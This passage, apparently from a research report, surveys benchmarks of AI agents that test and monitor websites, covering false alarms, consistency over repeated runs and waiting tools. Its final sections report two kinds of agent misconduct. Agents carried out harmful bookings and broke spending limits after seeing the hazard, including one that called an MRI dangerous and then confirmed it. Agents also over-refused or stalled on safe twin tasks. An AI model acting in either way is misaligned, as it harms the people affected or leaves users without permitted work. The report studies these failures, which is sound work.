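The calculation treats every test separately, but false alarms tend to share causes. If one small icon causes false alarms in 80 tests, a person who recognises the problem can quickly dismiss all 80. Repeating failed tests may also remove some false alarms, depending on how much the verdicts vary between runs. A team can measure its own false-alarm rate with little effort by running the agent on a version of the software that people have already checked thoroughly, where almost every failure is a false alarm.

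### Deciding what to test

PinATA received written test cases, whereas *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) also required agents to work out the test cases. The benchmark contains 100 web applications generated with Lovable, a platform that builds websites from written instructions. Human annotators wrote a checklist for each application and recorded which items it passed. They revised the applications until they contained enough defects to tell good testers from poor ones.

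The agent works in two stages. It receives the instruction that produced the application and turns it into a checklist, then operates the site in a browser and marks each item as passed or failed. A second model matches the agent's items to those on the human checklist. Coverage is the share of human items that the agent's list includes:

Coverage = human items with at least one match / all human items

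Any item that the agent leaves out counts as a pass, so a defect there counts as missed.

Coverage was between 60% and 66% for all ten models. They listed most of the functions mentioned in an instruction, but only 40–54% of the constraints, which are rules that may be left unstated. For instance, someone who asks for a meeting-room booking site may not add that it must block double bookings. An agent that lists only "book a room and check the confirmation" never tries to book the same room again for the same time, so it misses the fault if the site allows this.

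OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the best F1, 26.4%, with a precision of 25.8% and a recall of 33.3%. (Calculating F1 from these two averages gives about 29%, so the published figure is probably an average of the applications' F1 scores.) Claude Opus 4.5 had higher precision, 33.0%, but lower recall, 16.5%. Many false alarms came from pages that had not finished updating, which the agents mistook for broken functions.

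Kong and colleagues then gave agents the human checklist to carry out. GPT-5.1's recall rose to 63.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 32.1% to 61.0%. Much of the original weakness therefore came from choosing what to test. For a team that already has written test cases, the 26.4% figure is too low, but GPT-5.1 still missed over a third of the defects with the checklist.

Kong and colleagues attribute some of these misses to agents' tendency to pass an item when they see no clear evidence of a fault. This is risky because many faults leave the page looking normal. If a site shows "Saved" but does not store the change, for example, the agent has to reload the page to find out. Broken constraints were comparatively easy to detect once they were on the checklist, since the agent could see whether the site had accepted a second booking for the same room. Agents did worst on content,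 where they had to judge whether the text and pictures suited the site's purpose. The best F1 was 15.3%, and most models scored below 8%.

The scoring covers only the items on the human checklist. An agent gets no credit for finding a real defect that the annotators missed, and no penalty for a false alarm about something outside the list, so its precision in use could be higher or lower than measured. The models tested date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

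### Turning expectations into exact checks

A written expectation often leaves out things that a tester would take for granted. "The product is now in the cart" is true even if the site has doubled the quantity or deleted everything else from the cart. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestPilot*, published in July 2026, describe an agent that derives a more exact oracle from such sentences. For each step, it works as follows:

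1. A model splits the requirement into a condition that should hold beforehand, an action, and an expected result.
2. The model looks back at earlier pages to infer what the requirement leaves unsaid, such as that the cart should keep its previous contents.
3. It defines data structures, which the paper calls symbols, for the things involved. A product has a title, a price and a quantity, and a cart is a list of products.
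4. It writes assertions about these symbols in an extended form of the programming language Python. A precondition describes the page before the action, and a postcondition describes the page afterwards.
5. The harness checks the precondition, carries out the action and checks the postcondition. To do so, a model reads the actual values from the pages into the symbols, and ordinary code compares them.
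6. If an assertion fails, the agent tries again, and reports a bug if it still fails.

In the shopping example, the postcondition requires the new cart to contain every earlier item and the added product, with the right titles, quantities and prices. The subtotal must also satisfy:

New subtotal = old subtotal + price × quantity of the added product

If the cart holds a $30 camera and the user adds one $12 roll of film, the subtotal must be $42. A model that checks only a screenshot might accept $54, but the code will detect the error.

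The method makes the comparison exact, but it still relies on a model to read the values and choose the rule. A shop that takes $2 off a second item would correctly show $40, but this assertion would raise a false alarm. The agent needs a specification that mentions the discount, or a person who knows about it.

Teoh and colleagues evaluated WebTestPilot on four open-source applications for documentation, event management, invoicing and online sales. They wrote 100 test requirements and injected one bug into each test. To make the bugs realistic, they studied a sample of past bug reports and chose four types: missing elements, wrong data, actions with no effect, and broken navigation. They left out crashes and purely cosmetic faults.

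In a comparison run by WebTestPilot's developers, WebTestPilot had a precision and recall of 0.96, while PinATA had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.69. The difference reflects how well the agents operate applications as well as how well they judge the pages they see. In a separate trial of whether the agents could complete the test steps, WebTestPilot completed 99% of the tests and PinATA completed 8%. An agent that cannot operate an application will raise false alarms even if it judges pages well.

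Teoh and colleagues then recreated 22 bugs that users had reported. WebTestPilot found 21 and PinATA found 16, a much smaller gap than the one in their precision. In a warehouse-management system still under development, WebTestPilot found eight bugs with 56 tests in about 33 minutes. Five were data faults, such as a drop-down menu whose warehouses did not match the real ones. They don't say how many false alarms WebTestPilot raised there or how many bugs it missed.

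WebTestPilot's precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because every test in the benchmark contained a bug. With precision and recall both at 0.96, the agent found about 96 bugs and raised about 4 false alarms in 100 tests. At the same rate of false alarms per test, 1,000 tests with 50 bugs would produce about 40 false alarms and 48 bugs found, so just over half of the alarms would be real. This rough estimate is still far better than the 10% at PinATA's rates.

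The method also needs complete instructions. In a trial with GPT-4.1, the agent completed every test when given the original requirements. Removing a tenth of the sentences lowered completion to 70%, as did shortening the requirements or rewriting them in another style. Typing errors and filler words lowered it only to 93%. A team that gives such an agent meeting notes instead of proper test cases can therefore expect worse results.

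### Reaching, triggering and noticing a defect

An agent may miss a defect because it never opens the right page, never takes the action that exposes the defect, or sees the defect but doesn't report it. *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026; revised October 2026) measures these stages separately. Its benchmark has 508 defects taken from public bug reports, in 61 Android applications. It tests mobile applications, not websites, so its exact percentages may not apply to browser agents.

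In one defect, a task-list application still shows every task after the agent searches for "Exercise". The agent reaches this defect by opening the search, triggers it by submitting the query, and detects it by reporting that the list did not change. Display defects, such as a menu option that appears as a row of garbled squares, need no trigger because they are visible as soon as the agent reaches the screen.

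Chen and colleagues tested 13 systems in three groups. The table gives each group's average recall in a single attempt.

| Systems | Reach | Trigger | Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex | 93.7% | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| General-purpose models | 85.4% | 75.5% | 36.5% |
| Models specialised in operating screens | 48.9% | 40.3% | 4.2% |

The coding agents triggered most of the defects but failed to report about two in five of those. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, detected 57.0% of all defects, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra detected 54.5%. These models are recent, so old technology doesn't fully explain the weakness. The harness also matters, since the same Opus model detected only 47.4% without Claude Code.

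Chen and colleagues reviewed the recorded runs and found that agents sometimes attributed real defects to their own mistakes. For example, when a search has no effect, an agent may conclude that it pressed the wrong key and look for another way to find the task. As in the Volvo study, the attempt to recover hides the defect.

Claude Opus 5.5 also mistook its own error for a defect when it clicked on the wrong post in one application and reported that the navigation was broken. When run with Claude Code, it reconsidered the click, tried again and found that the navigation worked. If an action is safe to repeat, trying again is a good way to tell the agent's errors from the application's.

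The hardest defects to detect were those in which an action seemed to work but had the wrong result. For example, when an agent switches a stock-information application to Chinese, the language button changes from "EN" to "ZH" but the news stays in English. An agent that checks only the button will miss the defect. The best system detected 45.6% of these defects, whereas the best result for garbled text and broken icons was 65.2%.

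Claude Code's F1 of 69.4% implies a precision of about 89%. That is encouraging, but every scenario contained at least one defect, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report defects in an application that has none.

### A separate verifier

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a dedicated verifier, which they had built for their scoring system, could improve detection. In the scoring system, the verifier receives correctness criteria for the particular application, such as that closing a report window returns the user to the picture they were viewing. It compares each relevant action and its result with the criterion. Without a criterion, it may be impossible to tell a defect from a design choice. For example, a feedback form that returns users to the home screen is correct in one application and faulty in another.

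For the experiment on detection, the researchers added the verifier to three systems without retraining their models. Recall rose in all three:

- UI-TARS, a small model that specialises in operating screens, rose from 7.5% to 57.0%.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.4% to 61.3%.
- ByteDance's Seed-1.8 rose from 40.6% to 71.0%, above the best unaided system.

According to the paper's summary of what each component could see, the verifier had only the task, the screen and the history of actions during these runs, not the correctness criteria. The gains are therefore evidence for making verification a separate job, but they do not show how much app-specific criteria would add.

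The size of the gains is also uncertain. People judged the runs with the verifier, while the automatic scoring system judged those without it. A verifier can't detect a defect that the agent never triggers, yet UI-TARS's recall with the verifier was 57.0%, slightly higher than the 54.9% of defects it had triggered on its own. Part of the gain must therefore come from differences in the runs or in the judging. Such differences are unlikely to explain the rise from 7.5%, because the automatic system agreed closely with human annotators in an earlier check.

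### Deep states and web applications

The high scores for reaching defects also depend on where the agent starts. Chen and colleagues prepared each application with the data and settings that the defect needed. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied states that take many actions to reach, such as a late point in a game, using 61 tasks in ten applications, seven of them games. An agent that worked from screenshots and started at the first screen reached the required state in 7.8% of trials and completed none of the tests. With GPT-6 Astra, it reached the state in 21.3% of trials but still completed none.

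Peng and colleagues then had a model read the application's source code and write a checkpoint, a file that restores the required state directly. The agent now started from the right state in 36.6% of trials and completed 10.4% of the tests. These figures measure whether the agent could carry out a test, not whether it could judge the result. Most business websites are easier to move through than a game, but some faults also appear only after a particular series of events, such as an error in the third renewal of a subscription. A team can prepare that state in a test copy of the site, but restoring a checkpoint on the live site would change real customers' data.

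Agents also have difficulty recognising defects in web applications. Each task in *SWEeper-Bench* (October 2026) uses a web application with one known bug. Agents repair these bugs reliably if they receive a bug report, but they pass at most 59.0% of the tasks when they have to find the bug themselves. The researchers inspected four agents' runs on a task based on Focalboard, a project-management application. All four agents saw the failure, but only two treated it as a bug. The benchmark measures recall rather than precision, so it does not show how many working features the agents would report as broken.

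### What seeded defects and generated applications can show

Seeded defects are faults that researchers plant on purpose. They allow fair comparisons because every agent faces the same faults, and they can show at which stage an agent fails. However, the researchers decide how common and how obvious the faults are, and whether a test case leads to them. In the WebTestPilot benchmark, each test leads to its own bug. A benchmark's score leaves out faults on pages that no test case visits, although customers may find them.

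PinATA's failing tests are further from real defects, because Chevrot and colleagues changed the instructions but not the applications. An agent that notices a missing "Cancel" button might still overlook a wrong total on an invoice. Teoh and colleagues recreated reported bugs, which gives some check on how realistic the planted ones are. WebTestPilot and PinATA each had about the same recall on both kinds. But there were only 22 recreated bugs, all visible enough for someone to report. Defects that users have overlooked for years may also be harder for agents to find.

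Applications written by AI contain defects that nobody planted. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) uses 102 web applications that Claude Code wrote with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers generated each application once and did not ask for repairs. The applications had an average of 1.86 bugs each, and about 23% had none. Researchers can use the bug-free applications to count false alarms on healthy software, which they cannot do with a benchmark that has a bug in every test.

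Results from generated applications are most relevant to teams that build new software the same way. An online shop that has run for ten years has old customer records, many kinds of user account, and connections to banks and delivery companies. Its remaining defects may appear only for one kind of customer or on one day of the month. Kong and colleagues considered commercial sites unsuitable for their benchmark because such sites are usually well tested and change constantly. Agents may perform differently on them for the same reasons. People must also find the defects in generated applications before anyone can score an agent, and any defects they miss distort the results.

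The scores for PinATA, WebTestBench, WebTestPilot and GUITestScape measure the agents' findings but not the side effects of their testing. An agent that found every defect in an online shop but placed 50 unwanted orders in the process could still have perfect precision and recall. A team that wants to run the same tests on a live site needs separate evidence about the agent's actions.

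## Experiments on repeated runs and long-running monitoring

A benchmark score is an average over many tests, so it does not show whether an agent would reach the same verdict if it ran the same test again the next day. Consistency matters for a test suite that runs every night, and even more for a monitor that visits a site hundreds of times a day.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

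Suppose an agent attempts the same task k times. Researchers call its chance of succeeding at least once pass@k, and its chance of succeeding in all k attempts pass^k. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding every time. A high pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, is useful when someone can compare the attempts and keep the best. A tester who gets three passes and two failures from the same test can't choose among them this way, because they ran the test to find out which verdict is right.

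In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, the predecessor of the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. The agent, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with a harness called Agent S3, succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

### Small errors over many steps

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step test without an error about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 98%. Completing 99% of such tests without an error would require about 99.95% per step. At 99% per step, the chance that a 20-step test runs without an error five nights in a row is about 37%.

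Real errors are not fully independent. An agent may notice that it clicked the wrong link and go back, which makes a long test more reliable than the calculation suggests. Errors also tend to occur in the same places. An agent that cannot operate a particular date picker will fail there in every nightly run but may never fail on pages without one.

### Why a plain-language test can fail a correct site

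Testers call a test sound if it never fails a correct application. Salva and Taguelmimt argued in September 2025 that plain-language tests run by agents are inherently unsound, because the wording may be ambiguous and the agent may misread the page or take actions the test doesn't specify. In their experiments, some models interpreted "Assert that the term 'Course' is present 4 times" as exactly four times, and others as at least four. The same model sometimes changed its interpretation between runs.

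The readiness and observation checks catch some of these errors, because a failed check makes the verdict inconclusive. For a click, the strict readiness rule requires the named element to be on the page and to be a link or button. If the page does not meet this rule, an agent examines it instead.

The observation check can still miss errors because it relies on the agent's own report of success and a visible change in the page. If the agent clicks the wrong link, the page also changes. The test may then continue on the wrong page until an assertion fails, which produces a false alarm. Salva and Taguelmimt observed cases like this in their experiments.

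### Measuring consistency

Running every test many times to measure its consistency is slow, so Salva and Taguelmimt estimate it from how often the agent performs each type of action correctly. If that share is p, the consistency of the action is:

Consistency = 1 − 2 × √(p × (1 − p))

The result is 1 if the agent is always right, 0.72 if it is right 98% of the time, and 0 if it is right half the time. A check decided by a strict rule counts as 1, because the rule always gives the same answer. For a click or other navigation action, the formula multiplies the consistency of the readiness check by that of the action. The test's score is the average over all its actions and assertions.

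One test opens a university's site, clicks two links, and checks that the page has links and that some contain "ARTEMIS". With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, consistency is about 0.92 for each navigation action and about 0.74 for an assertion that the agent judges. If strict rules decide the three readiness checks and the "ARTEMIS" assertion, the test scores (3 × 0.92 + 0.74 + 1) / 5, or about 0.90.

Because the score is an average, it does not fall as the test gets longer. A test with 30 such clicks would score at least as high as one with three, although the agent has ten times as many chances to make a mistake. A high score does not mean that the verdicts are right either, since an agent that always fails also scores 1.

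In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure of consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. They treat consistency as only one part of reliability, which also includes how well the agent copes with small changes and whether it can predict its own failures. Across 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that large gains in accuracy over 24 months brought only small gains in overall reliability.

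### The Six Sigma threshold

Since no agent is perfect, Salva and Taguelmimt propose a weaker standard. They call a test "weakly unsound" if it fails a correct application only in rare circumstances. They take the threshold for "rare" from Six Sigma, a method of quality control in manufacturing. An agent must perform each type of task correctly more than 93.32% of the time. This is the "3-sigma" level, which they describe as the minimum that many industries accept.

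A 93.32% success threshold is low for testing because it applies to each action, not to the whole test. If an agent just meets it and its errors are independent, it completes ten actions without an error only about half the time. Two of Salva and Taguelmimt's test suites have around ten steps per test. To complete all ten actions correctly 93.32% of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.3% of individual actions right.

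Salva and Taguelmimt tried eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, running each test 20 times. One set of 16 tests mixed actions with assertions, and another 29 tests contained only assertions. The assertion-only tests let them measure the models' judgement separately, since a wrong click can make a later assertion fail.

Only Llama 3.1 70B passed the threshold on all three types of task, with an average accuracy of at least 98% on each. Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B scored 98% on readiness checks and 84% on assertions, but 78% on navigation. DeepSeek R1 14B judged pages fairly well but could not navigate at all. The researchers attribute failures to ambiguous wording, pages too long for some models to process, and errors in extracting page content.

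They then compared the estimated consistency of three models with the consistency observed over 20 runs. The average error was 2% for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 14B, but 30% for Mistral Nemo 12B, the weakest of the three. The estimates may therefore be least accurate for weaker agents, whose consistency teams have most reason to doubt.

These models are now old, and Salva and Taguelmimt left out the stronger, cloud-based commercial models. Their experiments covered only five websites, none known to have defects. The results therefore provide evidence about false alarms and repeatability, but not about how consistently an agent detects a real defect.

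### Repeated runs with newer models

Research from 2026 shows that stronger agents are still inconsistent, but less so than their average success rates suggest. The table compares an agent's measured success over repeated runs with p^k, the rate expected if every task were equally hard.

Besides OSWorld, this section draws on three benchmarks. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has 20 tasks about software incidents, *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests computer-use agents on visual software development, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has 507 business workflows.

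| Benchmark | Model | Success in one run | Success in every run | Prediction if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% (3 runs) | 34.6% |
| *CUA-SWE*, game tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 37.9% | 34.5% (3 runs) | 5.4% |
| *Incident-Arena* | GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 32.8% (5 runs) | 7.1% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 runs) | Below 0.01% |

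The *Incident-Arena* and business-workflow figures for success on every run are estimated from each task's success rate. All four results are far above the prediction because the agent succeeds almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others, and only the results on the remaining tasks vary much between runs. A team can therefore run each test several times on a version of the site it knows to be correct and set aside the tests whose verdicts vary. On the business workflows, Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 93.9% of tasks but had an estimated 17.6% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so a team using it would have to set aside most tests.

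An agent's overall score can stay the same between runs even when the results of individual tests change. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran browser agents twice on 278 tasks. In one mode, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but 17.3% of all tasks (about 48) changed result, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. With the Browser-Use harness, the same model's results changed on only about 8% of tasks, so the choice of harness can make an agent more repeatable.

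An agent's measured consistency can differ from one series of runs to another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports two series of repeated runs with a Claude Sonnet model under the same configuration. In one series, scores varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, scores varied on 46.0%. A few repeats are enough to reveal a very unstable test, but not to establish that a stable test will stay stable.

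The best models can be much more consistent when they don't have to operate a screen. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 467 workflows, which they carried out by sending commands directly to software. For the leading models, the share of workflows completed in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate. The tasks differ from those in browser benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of browser agents' inconsistency comes from reading and operating pages.

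### Repeated verdicts

Most of these experiments repeat tasks that don't ask the agent for a test verdict. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) repeated actual tests, though on a car's Android touchscreen instead of a website. Their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran six tests five times each. It could return OK, BUG or ERROR, where ERROR meant it had failed to finish.

| Test | Correct verdict | OK | BUG | ERROR |
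|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status bar | OK | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluetooth switch | OK | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| System settings | OK | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Search for the Seats app | OK | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Wi-Fi access point | OK | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Language selection | BUG | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 30 runs, 24 gave the correct verdict. The language-selection test, the only one of the six with a known defect, ended in BUG in all five runs. Each short test, with one to three navigation steps, gave the same verdict on every run, while the Wi-Fi test, which required a long route through the menus, produced all three possible verdicts.

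Azevedo and colleagues conclude that runs vary mainly in whether the agent finishes. Their Wi-Fi results, with one OK and two BUG verdicts, contradict their further conclusion that finished runs never disagree. Their description of defect detection as perfectly stable is based on a single defect. When the agent ran their full set of 30 tests once, it reported three of the five known defects and ended in an error on the other two.

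They also reran every test that had ended in BUG or ERROR, using the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the number of tests with a verdict from 22 to 28, but false alarms fell only from ten to eight. One reason is that a BUG verdict stood if the second run ended in an error. Another is that both runs used the same harness, so the stronger model faced some of the same problems, such as gestures the harness could not perform and messages that disappeared before the screenshot.

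### What makes runs differ

Models normally choose their output partly at random. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller models, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even without this randomness, a model's output can vary between runs because the screen may differ slightly. Cosmetic changes to the environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's result from 61.2% to 55.7%.

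Clearer instructions helped more reliably. When the researchers rewrote each task to state what counted as success, GPT-5's share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Claude did about as well with the original instructions when it could retry up to five times after being told that it had failed. A tester can't offer such retries because nobody knows yet whether the agent's verdict is wrong. The tester can, however, write a precise requirement such as "exactly four times" in the test case.

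The rewritten instructions drew on the benchmark's scoring rules, so they were probably clearer than most real test cases. Giving agents a plan based on their earlier runs had mixed results. After two rounds, GPT-5 improved from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

### Waiting for something to happen

Unlike testing, monitoring mostly requires an agent to wait. An agent that tries to make progress at every step may refresh the page constantly or give up. If it keeps every screenshot, its record of the task eventually becomes too long for the model's context window.

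Microsoft Research's October 2025 post *Tell me when* describes SentinelStep, a tool that repeats a set of actions at an interval until a condition holds. The tool first estimates a suitable interval, with more frequent checks for email than for quarterly earnings, and then adjusts it. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and returns to that state before each later one, so the agent's record does not keep growing.

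Microsoft tested SentinelStep on an early version of SentinelBench, a set of simulated websites where researchers can schedule the event the agent is waiting for. Success rates were high for waits of 30 seconds and one minute, with or without the tool. The tool raised success from 5.6% to 33.3% at one hour and from 5.6% to 38.9% at two hours, so the agent still failed most of the long tasks. At each of these two durations, the percentages would fit one success in 18 runs without the tool and six or seven in 18 with it. If so, the improvement is clear but its size is uncertain.

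*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents the full benchmark, which has 100 tasks on ten simulated sites. In 38 tasks, the agent only has to watch, for example until a share price reaches $520. In 42, it also has to act, such as by opening messages to look for an attachment or applying for a job that mentions a particular skill. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still waiting when time runs out.

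The researchers compared two ways of waiting. A "sleep" tool pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds, and then the model checks the page again. A "wait_for" tool compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second and calls the model only to judge new changes. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models they tested, on its low reasoning setting.

| | wait_for | sleep |
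|---|---|---|
| Success when the event never happens | 95% | 70% |
| Success when the agent only watches | 92% | 76% |
| Success when the agent must also act | 50% | 60% |
| Success on all tasks, up to 10 minutes | 75% | 68% |
| Success on all tasks, up to 40 minutes | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task, up to 10 minutes | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median cost per task, up to 40 minutes | $0.48 | $4.65 |
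| Median reaction time, up to 40 minutes | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

With the sleep tool, the agent ended six of the 20 tasks in which nothing happened, though it sometimes recognised that the condition had not been met. In one case, it contacted the user to say it had found no message mentioning them. Most of its failures in the 40-minute trial also came from stopping too early. It tended to pause for only five or ten seconds at a time, so longer waits cost more, and one task cost $31.15.

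The wait_for tool was cheaper and better overall, but worse when the agent had to act. This is probably because it watches one page at a time, and a new attachment inside a closed conversation does not change the text outside it. However, opening the conversation marks the messages as read. One task tells the agent not to open any chats because the senders would see that the user had read their messages.

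Some monitoring tasks also require memory. An agent can tell from one screenshot whether a post has 100 likes, but to report when the post has gained 100 more, it must remember the starting number. With wait_for, the older GPT-4o succeeded on 50% of tasks with a fixed target and 23% of tasks with a relative target. GPT-5.4 had no difficulty with relative targets, which is encouraging for tasks such as tracking a percentage change in a competitor's price.

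The benchmark is easier than real monitoring in one important way: the events it tests leave a lasting change. The blog post *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* says that brief events, such as a share price that dips and recovers, have not yet been tested. A three-minute website outage is another such event. The scoring is also lenient on tasks that only require watching, because an alert counts as correct whenever it comes after the event, even if the agent sent it for the wrong reason.

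### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for a monitor

A monitor that checks a site every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If it wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks, it raises about three false alarms a day. A team that receives this many may soon stop investigating alarms promptly.

A common remedy is to send an alert only after two failures in a row. If each check has a 1% chance of failing falsely and the errors are independent, the chance that two consecutive checks both fail falsely is one in 10,000. With 288 checks a day, that produces a false alert about once every 35 days.

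But repeated false alarms often have the same cause. If the owner of the classified-ads site moves the category menu behind an icon, an agent told to look for a visible menu will report a fault at 9:00, at 9:05 and at every later check until someone updates the test. The two-failure rule only delays the first false alarm by five minutes. A slow network or a cookie banner that covers the page can also cause repeated false alarms for an hour.

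The benefit of the rule therefore depends on how often one false failure leads to another:

| Chance that the next check also fails falsely | False alarms with the two-failure rule |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | About one in 35 days |
| 10% | About one in 3.5 days |
| 50% | About 1.4 a day |

A team can measure this chance from its own records by counting how often a second false failure follows a first. Using a different method for the second check, such as a conventional script or another harness, can make it less likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Grouping repeated failures into one alert keeps a redesigned page from producing hundreds of messages, though someone still has to investigate that alert.

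The rule also delays real alerts. If the site breaks at 9:01, the check at 9:05 fails, but the alert goes out only after the check at 9:10. An outage shorter than five minutes can affect at most one scheduled check, so it never triggers an alert. Missed faults lengthen the delay. If the agent notices a real fault in 90% of checks and its misses are independent, it notices the fault in both of the first two checks only 81% of the time.

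Repeating the check immediately after a failure shortens the delay but makes a temporary problem more likely to affect both checks. It also repeats any side effects of the check.

Speed and cost limit how often an agent can run. Checking a site every five minutes takes 288 checks a day. Volvo's test agent took about five minutes and cost $0.13 per task, so each check would finish just as the next was due, and a day of checks would cost about $37. The agent that Azevedo and colleagues tested took 8.4 minutes on average and cost about $1.62 per test on its first pass. Running it every five minutes would cost about $467 a day and require at least two copies running at once. A team could instead run a script every five minutes and call the agent only when the script fails.

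## Experiments on harmful actions that follow from ordinary instructions

An agent can damage a live site even when its verdict is right, nobody has attacked the agent, and the user means well. Researchers study this by giving agents harmless requests in simulated workplaces and recording what the agents change. Most of these agents were doing office work, so the applications to testing and monitoring below are inferences.

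A side effect is a change the agent makes that the task did not call for. If an agent is told to check that a shop's payment page loads and it places an order along the way, the order is a side effect. PinATA's unnecessary actions are a milder example of an agent doing more than its test case required. An irreversible action is one that nobody can fully undo. For example, a shop can refund an accidental charge but cannot take back the confirmation email. Some harm is visible only from context, not from the instruction or any single page. "Delete the old test accounts" sounds safe until another page shows that a customer is using one of them.

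### A hazard split between two screens

The benchmark *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on this last kind of harm. In one task, a colleague's email asks for a spa booking for Mei Lin. The session page says that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and Mei's client record says that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The booking is therefore dangerous, although each page is harmless on its own and none contains a warning.

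The benchmark has 600 scenarios of this type, each in several versions that differ in one place. In the safe version, the tub is at 32 °C. In another, the user's instruction includes a sentence stating the hazard. The agent works in a virtual machine with a webmail account and a booking site, and the shortest route takes 10 to 12 steps. The site's log records whether the agent confirmed the dangerous booking, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement.

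The table shows some of the results. "Thinking" means that the model reasons in writing before it acts.

| Model | Harm when the hazard is only on screen | Harm when the user states the hazard | Safe twins completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high effort | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1017 build), high effort | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
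| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The choice of model clearly matters, but the models with low rates of harm also failed to finish many of the safe twins. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped without finishing on 20.9% of them. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort did almost no harm, largely because it ran out of steps, and it failed to finish about three quarters of the safe twins.

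For a tester, an unnecessary refusal is also a failure. If an agent refuses to book a session for an invented customer on a staging site, it protects nobody, and someone has to investigate an inconclusive test. The refusal rate would probably be lower in ordinary testing, because the safe versions of these scenarios still contain alarming details. For example, Mei is still pregnant in the version where the tub is at 32 °C, and a cautious person might also ask before booking.

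In most of the harmful runs, the agent had opened the right page. The general-purpose Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models opened the page with the decisive fact about the person in at least 99.3% of runs, excluding a set of tasks that hid the fact in an unrelated email. When Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models with thinking answered "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks. When operating the site, these models carried out 18–51% of the harmful actions, including many they had said to stop, which made up 81–89% of those carried out. One agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the scan.

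The position of a warning also made a large difference. With thinking turned off, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did harm in 58.3% of runs when the colleague's email stated the hazard, but in only 14.4% when the user quoted the same sentence in the instruction. A general reminder to check the screen for danger helped less than naming the hazard, lowering the same model's rate from 77.6% to 55.5% when the hazard was only on screen.

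A test of a payment page could fail in the same way. Suppose a test case asks the agent to check that customers can pay. One page shows that the site is in production, and another shows a saved company card. An agent that doesn't connect the two facts would place a real order. If the findings of Zhou and colleagues apply here, a line in the test case such as "stop before clicking Place order" should protect the site better than a banner on the page or a general request to be careful.

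Even a clear instruction may not be enough to keep an agent within a spending limit. In a separate trial, the researchers replaced safety limits with limits such as a maximum price of £250 for a tour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with thinking broke the limit in 92.6% of runs when the limit appeared only on screen, and in 38.5% when the user stated it.

### Harm that appears during the task

In April 2026, Ding, Zhai and colleagues tested a wider range of harms in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*. Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 desktop and web tasks with harmless instructions. In 159 of them, the danger comes from the environment, such as a phishing page. In the other 141, which they call agent-initiated harms, the agent's own work causes the damage. For example, it forwards a document to someone outside the organisation without noticing that the document contains passwords. Some of these 141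 tasks involve a malicious file that somebody must have planted, so not all of them measure harm that occurs without an attacker.

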